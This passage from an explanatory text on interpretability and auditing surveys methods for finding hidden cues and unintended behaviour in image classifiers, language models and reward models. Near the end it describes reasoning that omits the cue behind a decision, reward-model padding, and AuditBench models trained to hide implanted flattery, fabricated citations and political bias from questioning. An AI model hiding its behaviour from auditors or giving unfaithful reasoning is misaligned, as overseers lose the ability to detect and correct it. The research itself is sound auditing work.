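The comparable figure for the fracture classifier is 43%, which its makers measured by pasting in the tag. The study would have classed this model as neither reliant nor normal and left it out. Saliency maps probably work less well on such partly reliant models than on the extreme cases in the study.

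Three measures compare maps by structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. By the study's rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for plain gradient maps on the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Reliant model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | 0.65 | 0.21 |
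| Cause for concern | Reliant and normal models' maps of images without the cue | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal models' maps of images with the cue | 0.51 | 0.48 |

A high first value is good because it means the map points to the cue. High values for the other two are bad because they mean that a reliant model looks normal when the cue is absent, or that a normal model looks reliant when the cue is present.

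The maps marked the tag when it was in the image. Across the three collections and four map methods, the first measure ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. So the maps helped with a visible cue, but only if someone examined images that contained it.

False alarms were a serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the *normal* models' maps of tagged images with the ideal map that marks only the tag, and found similarities between 0.41 and 0.81. For gradient maps of the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76, higher than the 0.71 for models that relied on the tag. Some of this similarity may come from large blank areas the maps share, but a person who saw the tag highlighted could not have told the two kinds of model apart.

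The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. The study concludes that maps of ordinary images do not reveal that a model relies on the cue, yet values near 0.37 mean that the maps differed quite a lot. Maps from two normal models may differ just as much, so little can be concluded from the values without that comparison. In any case, a difference between maps doesn't identify the cue.

In another part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some knew about the possible cues. They saw predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, a list of the most influential training images, or scores for how strongly the model responded to named concepts.

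People who saw only the reliant model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Uninformed people who were given any of the explanations rated it 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. Informed people's median was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with the concept scores. Some of the caution was unrelated to the fault, because the list of training images also lowered uninformed people's rating of the *normal* model from 4 to 3.

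Adebayo and colleagues advise computing saliency maps on inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the class that the cue favours. For the fracture classifier, this means computing maps for the "fracture" score on tagged X-rays. Someone who examined only untagged X-rays would be unlikely to notice the tag.

### Looking across many maps

Software that groups maps can bring out a pattern that a person looking at a handful would miss, and more recent work qualifies the conclusion that the user must already suspect the cue. *Spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, makes a map for every image, turns it into a list of numbers h, and calculates the similarity of each pair of maps i and j, for example as

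exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/(2σ²)),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It links each map to its nearest neighbours and uses the links to arrange the maps so that clusters stand out. A person then examines the images in each cluster. If a classifier recognises some horses by a copyright tag and others by their shape, the two kinds of map should form separate clusters.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on nine versions of five image collections. It worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures where the cue was the brightness of the background, but it produced usable groups for only five of the nine versions. In one collection of faces, a watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces. SpRAy assigned 30 of the unsmiling faces to the bold-watermark group, but only 6 belonged there. The test was hard because most versions had only 10 images in each of their rarest groups.

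Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They already knew what cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could have gotten the same results.

SpRAy also found possible cues that Delzer and Bender had not planted. In microscope images of breast cancer patients' tissue, it grouped together images partly covered by a black bar, all of which were in the same class. In a set of faces sorted by hair colour, it grouped pictures by background colour. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the classifiers used either cue.

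*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* makes the grouping more specific by comparing three models on each image: the model under examination, a second trained to predict a suspected attribute such as sex, and a third trained for the original task on balanced data. The method looks for regions where the first model's map agrees with the second's in ways that the third's does not explain. In one group of face images, the classifier misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures, and nine of the ten showed men. When the researchers ranked new images by the error rates of their groups, the top fifth contained well over a fifth of all errors. However, masking the suspected regions had inconsistent effects, and the paper calls those tests inconclusive. The method requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it shows where a suspected cue may act but does not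 find new cues.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method for describing in words what the segments most important to an audio classifier have in common. The method silences random combinations of 100-millisecond segments to estimate which ones matter most to the classifier. It keeps the most important tenth of each recording, and six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into a few concepts, which are kept only if at least three of the six audio models support them.

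Bolaños and colleagues tested this on five pairs of sounds, such as applause with laughter and birdsong with wind. For each pair they trained one classifier on recordings where the second sound always accompanied the first, and a clean one on recordings without the second sound. Four of the five classifiers trained with the second sound did significantly worse when it was missing, so the researchers counted them as having learned a shortcut. The method identified the second sound for three of the four: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birdsong it produced only "Continuous Sound", and a person would have to listen to identify that as wind.

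The bird shortcut is less certain than the other three. The test used different recordings for windy and windless conditions, and even the clean classifier did better on the windy ones, by 0.08 in average recall (the share of sounds it classified correctly, averaged over birdsong and everything else). The other classifier did 0.18 better on the windy recordings, so perhaps half of that difference had nothing to do with the shortcut.

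The method did not report the planted sound for any of the five clean classifiers, which is encouraging after the false alarms of 2022. But it did report "Beep" and "Explosion" for the clean applause classifier. Bolaños and colleagues think "Explosion" was a misheard burst of clapping and "Beep" came from music cut off abruptly. They think some of these unexpected concepts may be shortcuts in the data, but only editing the recordings could show whether the classifier uses them.

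### From a highlighted tag to a test

A beginner can use a saliency map to find a feature the model may rely on, then edit that feature in the input to test whether it does. For the fracture classifier, whose numbers are invented, the makers would compute maps of the "fracture" score for all 500 tagged X-rays, including the 23 without a fracture that the classifier got wrong. They would measure what share of each map's total score falls on the tag, then repeat this with an untrained copy of the classifier. If the tag stands out just as clearly in the untrained copy's maps, the highlight probably comes from the tag's sharp edges.

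If the tag stands out only in the trained classifier's maps, the classifier may well be using it. But the evidence that it does comes from the edits, and would hold even if no map had highlighted the tag.

Before concluding that a model ignores a cue, its makers should test adding the cue as well as removing it. Suppose a model computes min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is 1 if an X-ray shows a broken bone and x₂ is 1 if it has a tag. Removing the tag from an X-ray with a broken bone leaves the output at 1, because the break alone is enough for a full score, but adding the tag to an X-ray without a break raises the output from 0 to 1.

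Maps are most useful here for investigating how the classifier still found 261 fractures after the makers had painted out the tag. The makers can compute maps for those 261 edited X-rays and look at them together. If the highlights often fall on a plaster cast, the classifier may be relying on the cast, and the makers can test this by editing casts in X-rays they had set aside. If the highlights fall on the bone, as the makers hoped, they should still check by having a radiologist help them edit the fracture line out of some images and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes.

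## Probing and ablating inside the network

Input edits work poorly for cues spread throughout an image, such as the traces of a particular scanner. A model's developers may also want to know where the network represents a cue, for example to judge whether retraining its last layer would be enough. In either case, they have to examine the network itself.

### Reading the tag with a linear probe

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its *activations*. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a property from them. A linear probe for the hospital's tag computes

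p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w contains one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If p is above one half, the probe's answer is "tag". The makers of the fracture classifier would proceed as follows.

1. They choose a layer, run X-rays through the classifier, and save the layer's activations along with a note of whether each X-ray has the tag. They take equal numbers of tagged and untagged X-rays among the fractures, and again among the rest. Otherwise the probe could seem to read the tag while only reading the classifier's answer, which matches the tag on 927 of the 1,000 test X-rays.
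2. They split the saved activations by patient into a training part and a held-out part.
3. They fit w and b on the training part, without changing the classifier.
4. They measure the probe's accuracy on the held-out part, where guessing would score 50%.
5. They repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the classifier, which has the same design but random weights.
6. They repeat it on the trained classifier with the notes about the tag shuffled.

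Suppose the probe is 97% accurate on the trained classifier and 94% accurate on the untrained copy (these numbers are invented too). The trained classifier encodes the tag, or something correlated with it, in that layer. But the untrained copy does nearly as well without having learned anything. Its random layers scramble the pixels but keep most of the information in them, so the probe can still detect bright letters in a corner. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a flexible enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a comparison.

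The 97% is therefore poor evidence that training taught the classifier to represent the tag. It isn't evidence against this either, because both scores are close to the maximum. With 200 held-out X-rays, the 95% intervals would be about 94–99% and 90–97%, so the gap could be due to chance. Neither score shows whether the classifier uses the tag, and the evidence for that came from painting the tag out.

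*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, and treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted the evidence available to 13 language models into three states. The probes were 69% to 91% accurate with real labels and about 33% accurate, no better than guessing, with shuffled ones.

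This is reassuring about the procedure, since a high score with shuffled labels would suggest that held-out examples had leaked into training. But the untrained fracture classifier would also pass, with a selectivity of about 94 − 50 = 44 points. Hewitt and Liang's original 2019 version of the control is more demanding. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, it gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can then do well on new sentences by memorising words, so its score on the control measures how much of its success on the real task could come from memorising.

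An accurate probe may also be detecting the wrong property. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes for a concept often score well while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it. The "tag" probe could be responding to the look of images from that hospital's X-ray machine. The makers can test this by running the probe on the X-rays from which they have already painted out the tag. If it still predicts "tag" for most of them, it is detecting something else.

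A failed probe is only weak evidence that the network lacks the information. The information may be in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

### Removing what the probe found

*Amnesic probing* goes a step further by removing the information linked to a property from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. In its simplest form, this means subtracting the part of h that lies along the probe's weights:

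h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²) w.

Now w·h′ is zero for every X-ray, so the original probe gives the same answer for all of them. But the network may still hold the tag in other combinations of activations, which its later layers can use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. The makers should train a new probe on h′ before drawing conclusions. If the new probe finds the tag easily, the removal was incomplete, just as the small blinders in the early test of Hans did not fully block his view.

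### Three ways to switch off a part

*Ablation* inside a network means neutralising one of its parts and measuring what changes. The result depends on what replaces the part's normal output. *Zero ablation* replaces it with 0. *Mean ablation* replaces it with its average over a chosen set of inputs. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the part's output on a different input.

Suppose one part of a network outputs 5 for tagged X-rays and 3 for untagged ones, and half the X-rays have a tag. The next step subtracts 4 and outputs "fracture" if the result is positive.

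| Ablation | Output of the part | Score for a tagged X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 |
| Resample, from the same X-ray without the tag | 3 | −1 |

Zero ablation lowers the score by 5, which is everything the part contributes. Most of that is a constant that the next step depends on and is unrelated to the tag. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what distinguishes this X-ray from an average one. Resample ablation lowers the score by 2, which is the difference the tag makes.

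Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that zero is an arbitrary choice, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a part of a network. Mean ablation also involves a choice, because the mean depends on which inputs are averaged. If only a tenth of the X-rays in the averaging set had a tag, the mean in the example would be 3.2 instead of 4.

Resampling suits the fracture classifier because the makers already have 450 X-rays in two versions, with and without the tag. They can run the tagged version and replace one layer's output with its output for the painted-out version. If every later step depends only on that layer, the network will give the same answer as for the painted-out version, so replacing a smaller part, such as a few neurons, is more informative. If the probability of a fracture then falls about as far as it did when they painted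 out the tag, most of the tag's effect passes through those neurons. As a control, they can take the replacement output from the version with a patch elsewhere.

### Five heads for word problems

Each layer of a transformer, the common type of language model, has *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and an *MLP block*, which processes each position separately. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that this model needs for arithmetic word problems.

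Removing the heads one at a time would have taken 1,024 test runs. Instead, they removed a random 2% of the heads in each run and measured accuracy on 100 problems. After 100 runs, they fitted the model

y = β₀ + Φx + ε,

where y lists the accuracies, β₀ is the accuracy with no heads removed, Φ records which heads were missing from each run, x is the estimated effect of each head, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The fitting method pushes most of the effects towards zero. They then removed the five heads with the most negative effects and tested the model on the full collections. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

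| Heads removed | Word problems | Plain arithmetic | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five, zero ablation | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Top five, mean ablation | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

The intact model solved 78.5% of the word problems, so removing the five heads eliminated about half of its correct answers. If the loss had come mainly from setting outputs to an unnatural zero, mean ablation would have lowered accuracy much less. The gap of about 4 points between the two methods is smaller than the variation between repeated searches, so it probably doesn't mean much.

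The comparison with random heads is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing five heads chosen for the harm their removal causes will nearly always do more damage than removing five random ones. The stronger evidence is that removing the heads chosen on word problems also hurt plain arithmetic, which wasn't used to choose them, and barely affected the general tests.

The five heads are not a complete or fixed set. Two of them accounted for 35 points of the loss. On average, only a third of the top five were also in the top five found by removing heads one at a time. A model that kept its task-specific heads but lost most of the others did poorly, so these heads, though necessary for the task, are far from sufficient.

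### Damage that is not specific to the task

Removing a part can lower accuracy on a task because the model needs that part for everything. Bair and colleagues found several such "universal" heads and excluded them from the results above. Removing one in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on the general tests. On word problems, the model often repeated one sentence over and over. Someone who had tested only mathematics would have mistaken this head for a mathematics head.

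*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports a similar collapse in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Zeroing heads associated with trivia questions reduced its score to 0 on all four tests, three of which were mathematics competitions. In a related model with 7 billion weights, removing heads associated with reasoning raised the score on one competition from 40.0% to 53.3%. That competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is four more correct answers and could easily be chance.

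Li and Subramani measured how specific *circuits*, the small sets of parts that supposedly produce a particular behaviour, are to their tasks. They tested five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every part by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of the examples. The *specificity gap* is the difference between the damage from removing the task's own circuit and the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. They used two scoring methods and two levels of detail: whole heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons within the blocks.

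| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's parts that are in the task's circuit (median) | 89% or 78% | 4% or 5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 or 5.4 | 29.4 or 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent from one example to the next, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appeared from one example to the next. A random control is therefore not enough to show that a part is specific to a task. The makers also need to remove parts that matter for a different task, and to test the model on more than one task.

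These results don't contradict the finding about the five arithmetic heads, because Bair and colleagues removed only heads and set the universal ones aside. Li and Subramani's circuits included MLP blocks, which made up 14 of the 17 parts that all six tasks shared in one Llama model. The circuits also depend heavily on the scoring method. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average (1 means identical), less than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for two different tasks.

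### Backup parts

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant when another part does the same job. If two heads both carry the tag and either is enough for the classifier's answer, only removing both reveals that the classifier uses the tag.

Removing random groups of heads does not reliably solve this. If each run removes 2% of the heads, a given pair is removed together in about one run in 2,500, so a search with 100 runs would almost certainly never test that pair. The regression also assumes that the effects of separate heads add up and treats any interaction as noise.

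Park and colleagues studied models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning. When explicit reasoning was switched off, more heads became active, which they interpret as compensation for the missing steps. This is only indirect evidence about ablation, because they changed how the model answered rather than removing a part. It does suggest that a network can reach similar answers through different parts, and that a small drop in performance after one ablation is weak evidence that the removed part was unused.

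### Where a shortcut sits

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns that the usual method of fitting a probe with few non-zero weights picks arbitrarily among neurons that carry the same information. Another run could produce a different and equally accurate list, so the probe may not identify all the neurons that would have to be deleted to remove the tag.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tested ablation on a skin cancer classifier. Coloured patches appeared in 47% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. When the researchers pasted a patch into images of malignant lesions, the classifier identified only 37% of them as malignant. They computed a GradCAM map for each neuron in the last layer before the output, and switched off the neurons that had more than 70% of their highlighted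 area on the patch. Accuracy on those images rose only to 40%.

They then searched the whole network for connections they could remove without making it do worse on images that had no patch. Removing these connections raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 45%, but lowered it on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to 49%. Some of the connections that carried information about the patch evidently also helped the network recognise cancer.

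Retraining only the final layer on balanced data worked much better, raising the worst group's accuracy to 71%. The neurons that the retrained layer relied on focused on the patch about as much as before. So the network probably still encoded the patch but used it less.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tried to locate shortcuts inside networks in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs, like a hospital tag. The digit nearly always matched the photograph's class in the "skewed" training set and was unrelated to it in the "clean" set. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained pairs of networks side by side, which let them train some blocks on clean images and the others on skewed ones.

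Training every block of a small vision transformer on skewed images raised its error rate on clean test images from 3.4% to 17.5%. Training the first three blocks on clean images instead avoided about 81% of this increase, and training only the last block on clean images avoided about 80%. The shortcut therefore has no single location in the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute this to the early layers mostly encoding the misleading cue and the later layers mostly losing the features that the network should have used.

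Testing one block at a time would have been misleading. The shares of the damage avoided by giving just one block clean training added up to 151%, while the shares caused by giving just one block skewed training added up to only 3%. The pattern also varied with the cue. In a task of recognising blond hair, where the cue was a person's sex, the networks encoded the cue in later layers than they encoded the digit. Anyone repairing a shortcut by retraining particular layers will probably have to find out which ones work for that network and cue.

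### Sparse autoencoders and knockoffs

Neurons are hard to interpret partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from these. Its training minimises ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖² + λ‖enc(x)‖₁, where enc produces the features, dec reconstructs the activations, and λ sets how strongly the second term pushes features towards zero. Many of the features match something a person can name, such as a kind of word or a texture. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses them to list biases in collections of images, though it can find only what is encoded by CLIP, the network that supplies the activations. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), such features have shown promise for detecting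 simple misleading cues but often find nothing when the data differ from the training data.

With tens of thousands of features, many will match a label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits these false discoveries with *knockoffs*. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. The method fits one classifier to the real features and their knockoffs together, and computes W = |β| − |β̃| for each pair, where β is the weight of the real feature and β̃ that of its knockoff. For a feature with no real link, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method chooses the lowest threshold t for which

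(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1,

if the aim is to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active features of a small language model on 4,096 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and kept 129. The guarantee is only approximate here, because the knockoffs assume bell-shaped distributions and sparse features are mostly zero. The results also don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, since a feature with a weak link to the label can miss the threshold. More importantly for finding shortcuts, the method tests only whether a feature is linked to the label, not whether the model uses it. Ablating the 129 features would be the next step in testing that.

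### Cues that leave no errors in the test data

Comparing errors cannot reveal a cue that always agrees with the label in the test data. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, presents BEE, a method for finding such cues by examining the trained model's weights instead of its errors.

The method needs a network such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, so that a picture and its description get similar lists.

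1. BEE adds one layer on top of this network, with a list of weights for each class. The weights for "fire truck" start out as the embedding of the phrase "fire truck".
2. It trains only this layer on the labelled images. The weights drift towards whatever helps to predict the class.
3. Software writes captions for the training images and extracts short phrases. A language model and a dictionary then remove the phrases that name or describe a class.
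4. BEE scores each remaining phrase c for each class k as s = w_k·M(c) − min_j w_j·M(c), where w_k is the class's trained list of weights, M(c) is the embedding of the phrase, and the minimum is over all classes j. It keeps the phrases that score highest, with a cut-off where the sorted scores stop falling steeply.

On ImageNet, the phrase "firemen" scored high for "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checking them by hand. The model recognised the peafowl in every picture in the first set but in only 5.3% of the second, where it classified 93.4% as fire trucks. The added people may have made the bird harder to see, but that alone would not explain the "fire truck" labels. Ten other networks trained on ImageNet were also less accurate on the second set, scoring between 5% and 82%.

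They also removed every counterexample from the training data of three standard collections, so that the cue always matched the label. They then trained the layer and penalised it for favouring one class over another on the phrases BEE had found. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 43% to 58%, compared with 47% when they penalised randomly chosen phrases. It rose from 19% to 31% on a collection of online comments and barely changed on a collection of faces. BEE had evidently found phrases that mattered in two of the three collections.

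In doctors' notes on chest X-rays, it linked "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding those words to every note raised the classifier's miss rate on notes with a finding by 2.2 percentage points, a small increase in a dangerous kind of error.

BEE can report only cues that appear in its list of phrases and that the underlying network can represent. A program that captions X-rays would probably never mention a printed tag, so the makers of the fracture classifier would have to add that phrase and use a network that can represent what X-rays show. BEE also examines a new layer on top of a fixed network, so the classifier they plan to use may have learned different cues. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a way to list suspicious cues from the connections inside a vision transformer itself, again without anyone labelling them. With either method, the makers still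 have to test each suspected cue by editing inputs.

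## Finding unintended behaviour in language models

When a language model writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, many of its answers have no correct label to check them against. The model may also have learned an unintended habit or preference, such as flattering the user, that appears in answers to all kinds of questions.

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. This passage is also model output and can leave out a cue that changed the decision, so reading it does not replace testing the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, rejected one and approved the other, and did not give religion as a reason in either explanation. It described the applicant's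 ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but wrote in the approval that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

### Changing one attribute and comparing decisions

A single pair like this is weak evidence, because language models usually generate text partly at random and may give a different decision on the same case when run again. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore compare decisions on hundreds or thousands of pairs. Like UNMASK, their procedure uses language models to propose cues and edit the inputs, but it also checks whether the model under test mentions the cue.

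1. Software sorts the inputs into 10 groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, without seeing any decisions, and proposes attributes that might affect the outcome, such as gender or tone.
2. For each attribute, the language model writes instructions for adding it, removing it and recognising a mention of it. Another model discards attributes whose edits also change something else. This step removed 42% of the candidates.
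3. The model under test decides on the original inputs. The procedure drops any attribute that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
4. The model then decides on both versions of each input, beginning with about 200 inputs and adding more in stages. The procedure drops an attribute if the model cites it too often in the pairs where the decision changed.
5. The procedure applies McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, to the decisions that changed. Testing stops early if the evidence is already very strong, or if an attribute has almost no chance of reaching significance.

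The researchers tested seven models on three tasks: choosing job applicants to interview (1,336 inputs), approving loans (2,500) and admitting students to a university (1,500). The table shows how many models had a significant effect that they mostly did not mention, and how much the effect changed the acceptance rate, in percentage points.

| Favoured group | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
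| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |

No significant effect went in the opposite direction. Three models also favoured loan applicants with better English, and two favoured a formal tone. One model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

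In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more applications when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, with a p-value of about 0.000001. Over 2,500 applications, these figures imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority-religion version and 130 against it. So a large share of the reversals did not come from a consistent preference.

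The procedure found 34 of 40 hidden preferences that the researchers had planted in a model through its instructions. In the six misses, the software that detects mentions of an attribute had wrongly counted ordinary financial terms as mentions. All five repeated runs on one model found the gender effect, and four found the effect of better English.

An attribute's absence from the results is harder to interpret. The attribute may not have affected the model's decisions, the model may have mentioned it openly, or the language model in the first step may never have proposed it. The procedure found no hidden biases in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in the admissions task, but it had dropped 87% of the attributes because Grok mentioned them so often. In the loan task, Grok's responses described such details as irrelevant to the decision, and the procedure counts that as a mention. It could therefore miss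 a model whose responses describe an applicant's race as irrelevant but whose decisions still depend on it. Finding out whether an attribute affects decisions requires testing it whether or not the model mentions it.

The edits can mislead as well. One of them changed "Neil" to "Neila", a much rarer name, so the model could have responded to the name's rarity as well as its gender. Replacing a name with another of the same gender and ethnicity would be a useful control edit.

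### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The developer usually still has the original model and can compare it with the fine-tuned one, which may reveal changes that nobody would have put on a list of attributes. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automate this comparison for fine-tuning and other changes to a model.

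Both models answer the same prompts, which software groups by topic. The researchers reserve some prompts in each group for testing. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to the remaining prompts and describes how the two models differ. Another language model then reads this description and one answer to a reserved prompt, without being told which model wrote the answer. It gives a score from 0 to 100 to show which of the two models the answer fits better.

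If the description captures a real difference, the two models' answers should get different scores. The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two models, where 0.5 means no better than guessing. The researchers keep a description if the difference in scores is significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

The method was applied to three altered versions of Meta's Llama models. The first was trained on written reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The second had ten facts edited directly in its weights, and the third was trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the blind test, averaged over three runs.

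| Alteration | Statements about personality and values (135 descriptions) | Texts to complete (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model with ten edited facts often brought up the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edits had probably affected unrelated answers. A conventional test, which measured only how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to the personality statements, showed almost no change.

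The model trained to forget Harry Potter wrote incomplete or error-filled texts more often. This effect was weak, with an average AUC of 0.59, and someone who used only the personality statements would have missed it.

A description can pass the blind test without being correct in every part. In a trial with known answers, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and looked for it with prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one description identified the persona. Nearly all the descriptions passed the blind test, but only about 65% identified the persona. The others mostly described related but vaguer traits, which were still enough to tell the models apart.

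Many descriptions also combine several claims. According to one, the original Llama model digresses, contradicts itself and occasionally supports harmful statements, while the version trained on reasoning works step by step and is ethically cautious. A judge could recognise that version from the step-by-step reasoning alone, which would leave the claim about ethics untested. The researchers also summarised the descriptions as broader themes, such as the fact-edited model being more willing to justify harm or deception, but did not test these themes separately. A more informative test would split each description into single claims and give the judge one at a time.

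### Preferences in reward models

Some habits come from the way developers score answers during training. They often use a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer people preferred, y⁻ the other answer, r the score, and σ the same function as in a linear probe. As with a classifier, the loss contains nothing about *why* people preferred an answer. If they tended to choose longer or more heavily formatted answers, the reward model may learn to reward length or formatting, and the language model may then learn to pad its answers.

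*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find such preferences. The model reads two answers to the same prompt and proposes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. To test each proposal, the researchers add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. They use the results to train the language model to make better proposals.

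On one reward model, this training raised the share of proposals that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o, without special training, reached 36%. Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, the trained versions reached 38% to 48%, so more than half of their proposals still failed at least one test. About a quarter of proposals would pass both tests by chance if rewriting an answer moved its score up or down at random and any change, however small, counted.

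Rewriting an answer to change one behaviour can also change the answer's overall quality. A control would be to rewrite the answer just as heavily but leave that behaviour unchanged. An earlier method by Reber and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, uses a second rewrite to correct for such side effects.

The researchers identified six suspicious preferences in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, using 50 pairs of answers it had scored. It seemed to favour padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's details, extra related topics, decisive language and precise statements of uncertainty. Whether the last preference is a fault is debatable. In the paper's example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from a system that averages about 70% and varies by about 2 points between runs. One rewritten answer adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate, a figure with no basis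 in the question. But a range of 68–72% would be a more useful answer than 70% alone, so a reward model should not ignore uncertainty altogether.

He and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which they had added one of these behaviours to the worse answer. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on the discovered preferences. Better evidence that the preferences mattered comes from a second test, of bias in judging answers, where the score rose from 69.0 to 74.5 with the targeted data but only to 70.1 with ordinary data.

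### How well automated auditors find known behaviours

Language models can also carry out much of an investigation themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with implanted behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two kinds of further training to make the models less likely to reveal the behaviour when questioned.

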